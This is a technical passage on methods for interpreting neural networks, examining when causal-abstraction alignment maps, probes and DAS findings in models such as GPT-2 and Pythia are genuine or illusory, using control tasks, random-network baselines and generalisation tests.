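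This result depends on using a vector shorter than length 1. An orthogonal projection requires a vector of length exactly 1. If we rescale the vector to that length, the hidden state after the swap is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this example it removes the loss.

The rescaled test still doesn't help, because the halfway direction also passes. With its ignored part removed, it lies along the same line, (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the halfway direction keeps 40% of its effect and the third entry only 20%, so neither version of the test can identify the third entry as the genuine direction. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output matrix preserves 768 dimensions instead of one and the results for the MLP and the residual stream differ clearly.

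Wu and colleagues also argue that the direction in the MLP doesn't count as a finding, because its IIA was about 4%, while the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. By comparison, they report an IIA of around 85% in earlier work on a reasoning task with Alpaca, an instruction-following language model, even on inputs unlike the training data.

They distrust the other measure because it can change a lot while the model's behaviour stays the same. If a swap lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50%, but the model still gives the same answer.

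Makelov and colleagues prefer that measure because several components often contribute to the same computation, so changing only one may not change the answer. Wu and colleagues' own experiments support this reasoning. In layer 8, a direction in any single attention head had an IIA of 0%. But when they searched all the heads together, leaving out one at a time, IIA fell most without head 6 or head 10, the heads Wang and colleagues had identified. If a head that helps carry the signal can score 0% alone, a score of 4% doesn't show that the MLP contributes nothing.

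The objection to the experiment on facts is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and measured its effect on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that the corresponding algorithm only returns the source's answer, and that a direction trained on one pair would probably not work for other facts. The experiment still shows that a direction can change an answer through a route the model does not normally use, but it does not show that DAS would find such a direction with proper training and testing.

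When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also found the position of the names most clearly in the residual stream after layer 8, with an IIA of about 70%. But the two groups disagree about when a direction represents a variable. Wu and colleagues hold that the toy network has two correct abstractions, and that an unexpected effect in a real model would be a discovery about its causal structure.

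Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might really contain two subspaces that carry the position of the names and whose effects normally cancel. The sum and the difference of the disconnected and dormant directions would behave this way, and swapping only one of them would stop their effects from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because it would have to happen in many MLPs and because the swap also works when the MLP's weights are random.

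For researchers who only want a direction that changes the output under intervention, how it does so may not matter. But if they want to know which components carry a variable during ordinary use, the evidence favours Makelov and colleagues' reading of the MLP. The learned direction suggests that the MLP helps carry the position of the names, but swapping the entire MLP doesn't shift the answer as predicted.

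### How far a linear map can overfit

The experiment on facts raises the more general problem that even a linear map can fit the peculiarities of a small dataset. A k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional hidden state can be described by k perpendicular vectors of length 1, and specifying the subspace takes k(d − k) numbers.

1. The k vectors have kd entries.
2. Making them perpendicular and of length 1 imposes k(k + 1)/2 conditions.
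3. Rotating the vectors among themselves doesn't change the subspace, which removes another k(k − 1)/2 degrees of freedom.

This leaves kd − k², or k(d − k). The table gives some examples.

| Hidden state | Subspace | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 768 dimensions (residual stream of GPT-2 Small) | 1 dimension | 767 |
| 1,024 dimensions | 1 dimension | 1,023 |
| 1,024 dimensions | 512 dimensions | 262,144 |
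| 3,072 dimensions (MLP of GPT-2 Small) | 100 dimensions | 297,200 |

Wu and colleagues trained their directions in GPT-2 on only 200 pairs of inputs, so even a single direction in the residual stream had more parameters than there were training examples. This alone doesn't mean the directions were overfitted, because the parameters affect the results in a very restricted way.

The halfway direction shows both the danger and its limits. Suppose that m is a disconnected direction and u a dormant one, both of length 1. Swapping along (m + u)/√2 moves the hidden state along u by

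½(m·h_source − m·h_base).

If there are fewer inputs than ignored dimensions, we can usually choose m so that m·h takes any pattern of values on those inputs, up to a common scale. If each input appears in only one pair, we can then choose separately whether each swap moves the state forwards or backwards along u. The resulting fit would be accidental, though the movements might be too small to change the answers.

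Reusing inputs makes it harder for a linear map to fit by accident. Suppose a researcher takes three inputs and swaps the second into the first, the third into the second, and the first into the third. The three changes add up to zero, so they can't all be in the same direction. Combining the same inputs in many ways therefore tests a linear map more severely than using the same number of unrelated pairs. A non-linear map doesn't have to obey this constraint, which is why adding more combinations didn't rule out the map in the triviality proof.

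Makelov and colleagues measured overfitting by training DAS on prompts with only two names and a single template. The learned directions worked much better on those prompts than on a varied test set. But they had only a small effect in layers that don't carry the relevant information, so the overfitting didn't hide where that information was. The researchers had expected the directions to work in every layer.

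Testing on new inputs is a good check for overfitting, but it doesn't rule out an illusory direction. Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and it still had an effect. The disconnected direction in an MLP can vary with the position of the names as reliably in new prompts as in old ones.

A randomised network instead tests whether a method finds an explanation where training has produced none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this comparison as a standard control. Its title refers to a study in which a routine analysis of brain scans seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Researchers can randomise just one block, as with the random MLP in GPT-2, or the whole network, which tests something different. Geiger and colleagues randomised whole networks and found that linear DAS exceeded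 chance only if the hidden layer was very large. In both cases, a linear map found some effect in random weights, so the size of an effect means little without this comparison.

### Counting the explanations that pass

The debate about GPT-2 concerns one algorithm that could be in more than one location. Méloux and colleagues studied how often several algorithms or locations pass the same tests, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they first trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways.

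In the first search, Méloux and colleagues started with the location. They removed different sets of neurons and connections, kept every circuit that still computed XOR perfectly, and then labelled each neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. In the second search, they started with the algorithm, taking two formulas for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate gates. They accepted only matches with an IIA of 100%.

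| Search | More than one location? | More than one algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits first | Yes, 85 perfect circuits | Yes, an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit |
| Algorithms first | Yes, 159 perfect matches for the two formulas together | Yes, both formulas matched |

The number of interpretations per circuit exaggerates the problem, since some of them differ only in cases that never arise. In a circuit from another XOR network, one neuron receives the NAND of the two inputs (true unless both are 1) and their NOR (true only if both are 0). Méloux and colleagues could label this neuron either "NAND or NOR" or simply "NAND". NAND is true whenever NOR is true, so the two labels always agree on ordinary inputs. An intervention that made NOR true and NAND false could distinguish the labels, but the search for circuits didn't use interventions.

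The second search did use them, which makes its 159 matches more relevant to causal abstraction. But the test wasn't very demanding. XOR has only four inputs, which give 16 combinations of base and source for each gate. The accuracy measure also swaps only one gate at a time, and swapping several together might have eliminated some matches. Other matches may not conflict with each other, since a value can persist through several layers.

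Wider networks had far more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of matches in the search that began with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. In the search that began with circuits, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they left out the largest circuits to save time. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpretation.

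Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers, but they stopped falling at about four tasks. A network trained on more tasks may have less spare capacity for alternative explanations. That gives some reason to hope that large language models are less ambiguous than these toy networks, but they also have far more components. Méloux and colleagues trained one larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

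*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why more than one explanation can fit a network's behaviour. Sometimes the data are too weak to rule out the alternatives, and restricting the allowed explanations helps. In other cases, the network contains redundant mechanisms, each of which could produce the behaviour. Requiring linear maps is a restriction on explanations, so it can help with the first problem but not with redundancy, which calls for more varied interventions.

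Méloux and colleagues matched gates to groups of neurons, not to arbitrary directions. Allowing rotations as well could only add matches.

The test still rejected most candidates. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and only four produced a valid match. Some of the other 52 might match if rotations were allowed, but the hand-built XOR network discussed earlier shows that rotations can't make every wrong algorithm match. Assuming linearity therefore gives researchers a test that an algorithm can fail. If an algorithm passes, others may pass too, and testing only that one doesn't show how many.

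## Limiting the complexity of the alignment map

A non-linear map can separate two variables that share a magnitude code, which no linear map can do. Researchers could allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity, so that a simple map with a high IIA would count as better evidence than a complex one with the same score. Sutter and colleagues describe their dilemma as this trade-off between a map's complexity and its accuracy, and they see no principled way to balance the two. They also point out that researchers had the same dispute over probes and never settled it.

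### The earlier dispute over probes

A probe may predict a property from a network's hidden states because the network represents that property, or because the probe has learned to work it out itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. We wouldn't expect a network to represent these random tags, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

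The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with a matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The largest probe is barely more accurate than the linear ones but can memorise far more, so its accuracy reveals less about ELMo. However, when the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, the most accurate probes were non-linear even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned them for selectivity.

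Control accuracy also depends on the hidden states, because some make it easier to identify the word. The same linear probe scored 75.7% on random tags with an untrained network and 65.2% with ELMo's second layer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags ranked worst by selectivity among the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

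Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. Suppose a sender has the hidden states and the correct tags, and a receiver has only the hidden states. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the tags. If both have the same probe, and it gives a tag probability p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe at first, and Voita and Titov count the extra bits this requires in two ways.

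- The variational code includes the probe's weights. Its length is KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)], where α is a distribution over weights agreed in advance, β is the distribution after training, and the average is over weights drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the weights and the second is the cost of the tags yᵢ given the hidden states xᵢ.
- The online code sends no weights. The sender transmits a first block of tags at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible tags. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The code is short if the probe learns from few examples.

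For ELMo's first layer, the variational code took 85 thousand bits for the real tags and 470 thousand for the random ones. Without a probe, the real tags took about 5 million bits. In the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still had the longer code.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to any restriction on probes. To measure how much information a hidden state R carries about a property T, researchers need the mutual information H(T) − H(T|R), where H measures uncertainty. A probe's average error in bits equals H(T|R) plus a term that is never negative, so the probe with the lowest error gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

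But this estimate is uninformative about the network. If different sentences always produce different hidden states, the hidden states carry exactly as much information about T as the sentences do, whether the network is random or trained. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a definition of how easy information is to extract. The triviality theorem also assumes distinct hidden states, and it leads to the same need for a definition.

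Later that year, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, proposed reporting accuracy and complexity together. They train many probes and keep those on the Pareto frontier, where no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. If we use accuracy on random tags as a rough measure of complexity, the 10-unit probe in the table has no advantage over the linear probe, which is simpler and equally accurate. The other three show how much complexity increases with each gain in accuracy.

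*Pareto Probing* measures complexity in several ways, including the rank of a linear probe's matrix and the probe's accuracy on training data with shuffled labels. It summarises a frontier by the area under it, called the hypervolume. The paper also shows that simplicity can't be the only goal, because vectors that merely identify the word, and even random vectors, almost always seemed to encode more linguistic structure than BERT when judged only by simple probes.

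### The same measures for alignment maps

Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues applied control tasks to causal abstraction in 2024. For the prompts about gifts, one possible control would give each name a random bit. The control algorithm stores the giver's bit, then names the right recipient if the stored bit is still the giver's own, or the other person if an intervention has changed it. It always solves the task on ordinary inputs, but a network doesn't need the bits to do so. Selectivity would be the IIA for the real algorithm minus the IIA for the control, with maps of the same size for both.

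Testing whether an alignment map can fit random bits would expose maps that memorise, but it might miss maps that compute a wrong algorithm themselves. A wrong algorithm usually follows a simple rule, so a map can compute it without the memorisation that random bits require. For example, the RevNet that matched And-Or to networks trained on And-Or-And might fail to memorise random bits for a large set of inputs. It would then look selective even though it matched the wrong algorithm.

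Description length can be applied to alignment maps if the sender transmits the algorithm's predictions under intervention and the receiver already has the network and the inputs. This measure handles the map in the triviality proof well, because a map that merely lists the results saves no bits over sending the results directly. In the XOR network, the 12 genuine swaps allow 4,096 patterns of results, so specifying one pattern takes 12 bits.

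The measure is much less effective against trained maps. The ten-layer RevNet for hierarchical equality has about 180,000 bits of weights, while the training set has 1,280,000 interventions with two possible results each. If the map predicted them all, its weights would take only 0.14 bits per result, compared with 1 bit for sending the result directly. The researcher can lower this figure as far as they like by adding interventions, because the algorithm supplies the right answer for every swap. Probing for parts of speech, by contrast, needs text with correct tags. A short description therefore shows that some rule connects the hidden states to the predictions, but not whether the network or the map applies it.

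A frontier for alignment maps would plot the best IIA at each level of complexity. Sutter and colleagues' results for RevNets of different depths roughly trace such a frontier. For linear maps, the number of dimensions assigned to each variable is a more natural measure of complexity than the size of the matrix entries. Entry size doesn't indicate complexity here because an orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector.

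### Testing against random networks

All these measures are more informative when researchers also apply them to an untrained network. Voita and Titov did this for probes by replacing ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random ones. First-layer accuracy on part-of-speech tags fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the variational code grew from 209 to 273 thousand bits.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the hidden states are equivalent controls for probes. For alignment maps, similar controls can support different conclusions. On hierarchical equality, RevNets did well above chance at matching random networks to the algorithm that computes both equalities, even though their failure to match the algorithm that stores only the first object might suggest that they are too weak to create a false match.

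*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a hypothesis test. For an alignment map, it would run as follows:

1. The researcher fixes the algorithm, the layer, the size of the map and the amount of training.
2. The researcher trains a map on the real network and measures IIA on new pairs of inputs.
3. The researcher creates B null networks, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights.
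4. The researcher trains a fresh map on each null network in exactly the same way and measures its IIA.
5. The p-value is (1 + the number of null networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

A small p-value means that random networks rarely match the algorithm this well. The test is valid for any number B of null networks, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 null networks and 0.0099 for 100.

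Random Pythia networks score about as well as trained ones with an eight-layer RevNet, so the p-value would be large and the researcher could not count the match as a finding. With a linear map, the fully trained 410-million-parameter model would pass at the 5% level if it scored higher than each of 20 random copies.

The paper demonstrates the test only on probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model in any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. The paper cautions that the other layers don't necessarily lack this information, since much of it is already available from the words and is preserved by random layers.

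Running the test on alignment maps would take more computation, because each null network needs its own map, and training these maps was slow and erratic in the Pythia experiments. If a researcher tuned the map carefully for the real network but not for the null networks, the p-value would be too low.

The choice of null network determines what the test can show. Besides random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using a partly trained checkpoint or applying a random rotation to the hidden states. A rotation would be useless for testing linear alignment maps if the later layers undo it, because the search could build it into the map and reach the same IIA as it would without the rotation.

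Comparing a trained network with one whose weights are fully random tests whether training made a difference, but not whether the network follows the proposed algorithm instead of another. A network trained to follow a rival algorithm is a better null network for testing that. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, for example, the networks trained to follow And-Or could serve as null networks for And-Or-And. Judging by the reported scores, And-Or-And would probably pass this test with a linear map but not with a ten-layer RevNet. However, researchers can build such null networks only for rival algorithms they have thought of, and training a large language model to follow each one would be expensive.

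### How much accuracy should buy how much complexity

Selectivity gives the real task and the control task equal weight, so one extra point on the control task cancels one extra point on the real task. In the table, replacing the linear probe with the 1,000-unit probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. Selectivity therefore favors the linear probe, but there is no particular reason to weight the two tasks equally.

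Description length does not avoid the problem, even though it measures everything in bits. The number of bits needed to encode a set of weights depends on the distribution agreed in advance, and *Pareto Probing* points out that a researcher can choose this distribution to favour some probes over others. Voita and Titov's two codes also usually but not always agree. For probes that used ELMo's second layer to predict whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network than for the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 thousand bits), while the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 against 65 thousand bits).

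A frontier doesn't require us to decide how to weigh accuracy against the complexity of the map, but reducing it to a single number does. Suppose that a trained network reaches an IIA of 95% with a one-layer map and never improves, while a random network stays at 50% until the map has four layers and then reaches 100%. The area under the curve is larger for the trained network if we stop before 31 layers, and larger for the random one if we go further.

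Even the order of maps from simple to complex depends on the family they come from. RevNets consist of slides, which shift some coordinates by a function of the others, so we might measure complexity by the number of slides. Take the magnitude code, in which the hidden state (2a + b, 0) stores two bits. Two slides are enough to separate them:

1. Add to the second entry a function of the first that equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 at the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. This gives (2a + b, b).
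2. Subtract the second entry from the first. This gives (2a, b).

For the network whose hidden state was its two inputs rotated by 20°, undoing the rotation takes three slides. Two aren't enough, because the entry that changes first would end up as its old value plus a function of the other entry, whereas a rotation by 20° has to multiply the old value by 0.94. So the non-linear map is simpler than the linear one if we count slides, but more complex if we measure how far a map departs from linearity. Neither measure is wrong, and they would favour different explanations.

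Researchers don't need to decide how heavily to penalize complexity if they compare a trained network with a random one, using the same kind of alignment map with the same capacity for both. A consistent gap between the two must then come from training. Measuring complexity on a different scale, such as the logarithm of the number of weights, doesn't change this gap, because it affects both networks' results equally. If the trained network scores higher at every level of complexity, it also scores higher under any penalty. By this standard, the Pythia results are informative, since maps with one or two layers matched the largest model perfectly only later in training.

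But the gap depends on the complexity of the map. On that model, it is large for simple maps and disappears for maps with eight layers, so researchers would have to choose the complexity in advance or correct for the number of levels they tried. The gap can also have the wrong sign, as it did for the two smallest Pythia models, where training may have made the information in the hidden states harder to extract. It therefore reflects how training changed access to information in general, as well as whether the network learned the algorithm.

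A gap between trained and random networks also doesn't identify the algorithm. Training on the six-object task probably makes the equalities easier to extract, which would help both And-Or and And-Or-And. Both algorithms could then align better with trained networks than with random ones at the same map complexity. Researchers could instead compare how simple a map each algorithm needs, but for networks trained on the task alone, the result depended on the family of maps. Linear maps favoured And-Or, while small RevNets favoured And-Or-And.

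## Requiring explanations to hold on new inputs

Researchers can require an alignment map to predict results for inputs and interventions that they did not use to build it, instead of limiting the map's complexity. A map like the one in the triviality proof only lists the right result for each swap, so it contains no information about inputs outside that list. This requirement comes partly from philosophy, where a dispute about mappings with too few constraints began long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks.

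### Putnam's rock

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each one. Many people in cognitive science believed that having a mind means implementing the right automaton. If Putnam was right, they had to either give up that belief or accept that rocks have minds.

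*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument using an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

1. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly, so its complete physical state is never the same twice.
2. Let s₁ be the set of all physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇.
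3. Count the rock as being in A whenever its state belongs to s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in B whenever it belongs to s₂, s₄ or s₆.

The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does. This method works for any automaton that takes no input, because we can assign its states to the rock's states in whatever order we need.

Chalmers replied that an implementation must also support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. Putnam's rock fails this requirement in two ways. If something had disturbed it at 12:03, it might have entered a state outside all seven sets. And if the automaton also has a state C that leads to a state D, nothing about the rock corresponds to this rule, because Putnam's mapping covers only the states the rock went through to match one run of the automaton.

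But Chalmers then showed that some very simple systems satisfy the counterfactuals too. Suppose that a system contains a clock, which reliably moves through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. He thinks most physical systems contain something of both kinds. For an automaton in which A and B alternate, and so do C and D, we can use this mapping:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
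|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

If the system were in a state that counts as C, it would next move to one that counts as D, whatever its surroundings. These counterfactuals are all true, yet choosing a different automaton changes only the mapping, not how the clock and the dial behave.

Chalmers's eventual solution was to require more structure. He described automata whose states have several components and required each component to correspond to its own part of the physical system. The causal relations between the parts must also match those between the components.

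### Why counterfactuals do not prevent triviality

The triviality theorem applies to causal abstraction even though the method seems to meet these demands. Causal abstraction compares what would happen under interventions and gives each node of the algorithm its own coordinates. The theorem still applies because the alignment map determines which physical change counts as changing a variable.

In the XOR network example, the algorithm that stores a implies that, on the input 00, the output would be 1 if the stored value of a were 1. This claim has no meaning for the network until the map specifies which hidden state stands for "a is now 1". If the map is unrestricted, the counterfactual is true only because we chose a state from which the network outputs 1. Hidden states that occur only under intervention give us the same freedom as the extra dial settings in Chalmers's example.

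Requiring separate parts does not help either, because an unrestricted map can define the new coordinates in any way. The requirement would constrain the map somewhat if the parts had to be individual neurons or linear subspaces, but that restriction is already an encoding assumption.

### Explanation as prediction

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard respond directly to the triviality theorem. They define implementation as distributed abstraction with alignment maps from some permitted class. They accept that if the class includes every invertible function, a network meeting the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task.

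They don't consider this a disaster, because they think a causal explanation should help us control a system and predict what would happen if things were different. A perfect alignment map lets us do both, so they suggest reading the proof as a method for controlling a network through the variables of any algorithm we choose. They compare the proof to older theorems in control theory and related fields, which show that an agent that behaves successfully must have a certain internal structure.

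This defence of unrestricted maps is not very convincing. A researcher who can overwrite a hidden state can already make the network give any output it can produce. The map adds names for these interventions, but the names could come from any algorithm, so we learn little from this control about what the network does when nobody intervenes.

But Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that a true claim that a system implements an algorithm may explain very little. We usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, including after further training. Most tasks also have no exact boundary. A good explanation should therefore predict behaviour in new circumstances.

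Their example is a child who can do hierarchical equality with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. We might explain this by saying that the child judges whether each pair matches and then compares the two judgements. If that is right, and the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the supposed variable for "same" represented at most sameness within a narrow range of objects.

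A map that relies on forms of encoding the network doesn't use probably won't assign new inputs to the right values. This may justify using linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, but it predicts that researchers will have to deal with more complicated shapes. It doesn't specify which maps to allow, and suggests that the answer may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

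The paper leaves the dilemma unresolved, but it shifts the question from which maps are legitimate to which maps predict well, and experiments can help answer that. It cites 2025 research by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and then predicted how the models would do on altered versions of a task. For example, one task asks whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had fitted the new input into the algorithm they already used. This test is demanding because the explanation has to predict the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

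### New sentences and new names

Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on indirect object identification. In their main experiments, the training and test data had no sentences in common but could share names. In this setup, flexible maps aligned the algorithm with Pythia models whose weights were random. They then repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model, using different names for training and testing.

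On new names, even complex maps no longer aligned the algorithm with the model when its weights were random. With trained weights, the non-linear map still had a perfect score, and the linear map scored reasonably high. Sutter and colleagues' detailed results show the failure only for the random network, but their general discussion omits this restriction, which might suggest that non-linear maps can't generalise. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a trained network from a random one using flexible maps, which testing on new sentences alone had not done.

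The difference probably arises because the trained model can already copy names. In a random network, no training has linked the traces a name leaves in the hidden state to the hidden states that produce that name as output, so the map has to learn this link separately for every name. In the trained model, the later layers can copy a name from the prompt, and the map only has to change which of the prompt's two names they copy.

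This result is encouraging, but it comes from one experiment on one layer of one model. Training flexible maps was also unreliable in these experiments, so it would be useful to know how often the result recurs with other seeds and settings. Sutter and colleagues also did not test a rival algorithm on the new names. The experiment shows that the map depends on something the model learned, but not that the model uses this particular algorithm.

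The experiments on small networks give more reason for caution. The objects in those tasks were random lists of four numbers, so almost every object in the test data was new. The false matches that RevNets found still held on the test data. Sutter and colleagues note that their maps generalise to unseen data and suggest studying why.

One reason may be that the new objects were very similar to those in the training data. Each of the four numbers lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and more than a million interventions involve several million objects. By a rough calculation, a new object is typically about 0.01 away from one in the training data, so a continuous map can give nearly the same output for both. In a random network, a name that is missing from the training data has no such close neighbour. To make the two tests more alike, researchers could train a map on objects from one part of the range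 and test it on objects from another.

### Results on a shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing alignment methods on common test data, with one track for locating causal variables. Among the methods tested, DAS did best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons.

The benchmark became the basis of a public competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Only one team entered the track for causal variables, submitting two extensions of DAS. One passes the rotated coordinates through tanh, which squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. The other also adds a small neural network, but only during training.

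The table gives IIA on the test data, averaged over layers and types of source input. A dash means the team submitted no result.

| Variable and model | DAS | With tanh | With tanh and a network in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city, Llama-3.1 8B | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country of a city, Llama-3.1 8B | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language of a city, Llama-3.1 8B | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, Llama-3.1 8B | 77 | – | 81 |
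| Position of the right answer, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| Carried digit in addition, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 | 53 | – |

The gains for cities are large, and they also appear in the best single layer, where the score for the country rises from 64 to 79 with tanh. These gains may not show that non-linear maps find real structure that rotations miss, because the final interventions did not use the extra network, and the version without it did about equally well.

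The tanh may not matter to the final interventions either. Suppose the method applies tanh to each rotated coordinate, swaps some coordinates and then undoes tanh exactly. This gives the same result as swapping the rotated coordinates directly, because tanh acts on each coordinate separately. If the team's method works this way, its maps allow the same interventions as rotations do, and the better scores come from how it trains the maps. Ordinary DAS would then have failed to find the best rotation, which is another reason to be careful with a low score for a linear map.

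Arad and colleagues warn that the more expressive method may itself have learned the variable, and they ask for further controls. They report no scores on random networks, which would help show whether this happened. The benchmark's hidden test set for indirect object identification could also have provided a second test with new names, since its names and objects don't appear in the public data, but nobody entered the causal-variable track for that task.

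### Explanations that fail on the next input

An explanation can match a network exactly on every available input and still be wrong about how the network works. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that copies x₁ to an intermediate value, copies that value to the output, and ignores x₂. Suppose we only use the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

We propose an algorithm that copies its single input to an intermediate node and then to the output. We match the algorithm's input to x₂ and its intermediate node to the network's intermediate value. The algorithm and the network agree on both inputs tested, even if we force the intermediate value to 0 or 1. The match is exact by this test, which suggests that x₂ causes the output. But on the new input (1, 0), the algorithm predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

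Because x₁ and x₂ always have the same value on the inputs we used, reading the algorithm's input from either one gives the same result. This problem arises here without any non-linear map. We can find out which one the network uses only by testing it on an input where they differ.

Testing more inputs would not remove the difficulty altogether. Suppose an explanation fits a network on n inputs, numbered 1 to n. A second network that receives this number as part of its input could behave exactly like the first up to number n, but add 1 to all its values after that. The explanation would fit both networks on the first n inputs and fail for the second network on the next. To rule out such cases, we have to assume that the network works in much the same way on untested inputs.

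A researcher could instead limit the explanation to inputs where x₁ = x₂. It would then make no false predictions about ordinary inputs, and we may want to allow explanations that hold only in typical cases. But it would still identify the wrong cause, because disconnecting x₂ would change nothing. Geiger, Harding and Icard say it is hard to see what more we could demand if we only want to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one system. This example suggests we can demand more, because it matters which input the network uses even when the two are equal.

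### Which new cases to use

The examples suggest that, to choose a useful test, a researcher has to think about how a wrong explanation might have succeeded and choose inputs for which that would no longer work. New sentences with familiar names were too easy, because a map could rely on what it had learned about each name. Using new names prevented this. In the network with two inputs, a useful test separates two quantities that had always changed together.

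A test can also be too hard. If a language model adds two-digit numbers correctly but fails on ten-digit ones, a map trained on the short sums will probably fail on the long ones too. That doesn't refute the explanation of how the model adds short numbers. Researchers should therefore first check the network's ordinary accuracy on the new inputs. Even if the network is accurate, it may be using a different method on them, so researchers should say in advance which inputs the explanation covers. Otherwise, they could excuse any failure by narrowing the claim afterwards.

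An explanation can also be tested on new kinds of intervention. For the algorithms with two variables, Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on swaps of each variable alone and of both together. A stricter experiment would train on single swaps and test on joint ones. With 1,000 inputs and two variables, there are about 2 million ways to replace one variable with its value from another input, but about a billion ways to replace both when the base and the two sources are all different. A map that has separated two variables the network uses should get the joint swaps right without further training, whereas a map that has only fitted the single swaps could give almost any result.

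### Maps that compute the answer can also generalise

Some maps that do part of the computation themselves would pass all of these tests. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a circuit for hierarchical equality that stores the final answer and whether w = x, but not whether y = z. The circuit computes the final answer from all four objects and then copies it to the output.

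We can still recover that equality. Write 1 for True and −1 for False, and let L and R stand for the left and right equalities. The final answer is then LR, so the circuit stores (L, LR). Multiplying the two values gives R, because L² = 1. The map

(u, v) → (u, uv)

therefore turns (L, LR) into (L, R). It is its own inverse on these four states, and some smooth invertible map of the whole plane agrees with it there.

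Suppose the base has L = 1 and R = −1, and we want to replace L with −1 from a source. The circuit stores (1, −1), and the map leaves this pair unchanged. The swap gives (−1, −1), which maps back to (−1, 1). The output is now True, which matches the algorithm that compares both equalities. The outputs also match for every other swap, including joint ones.

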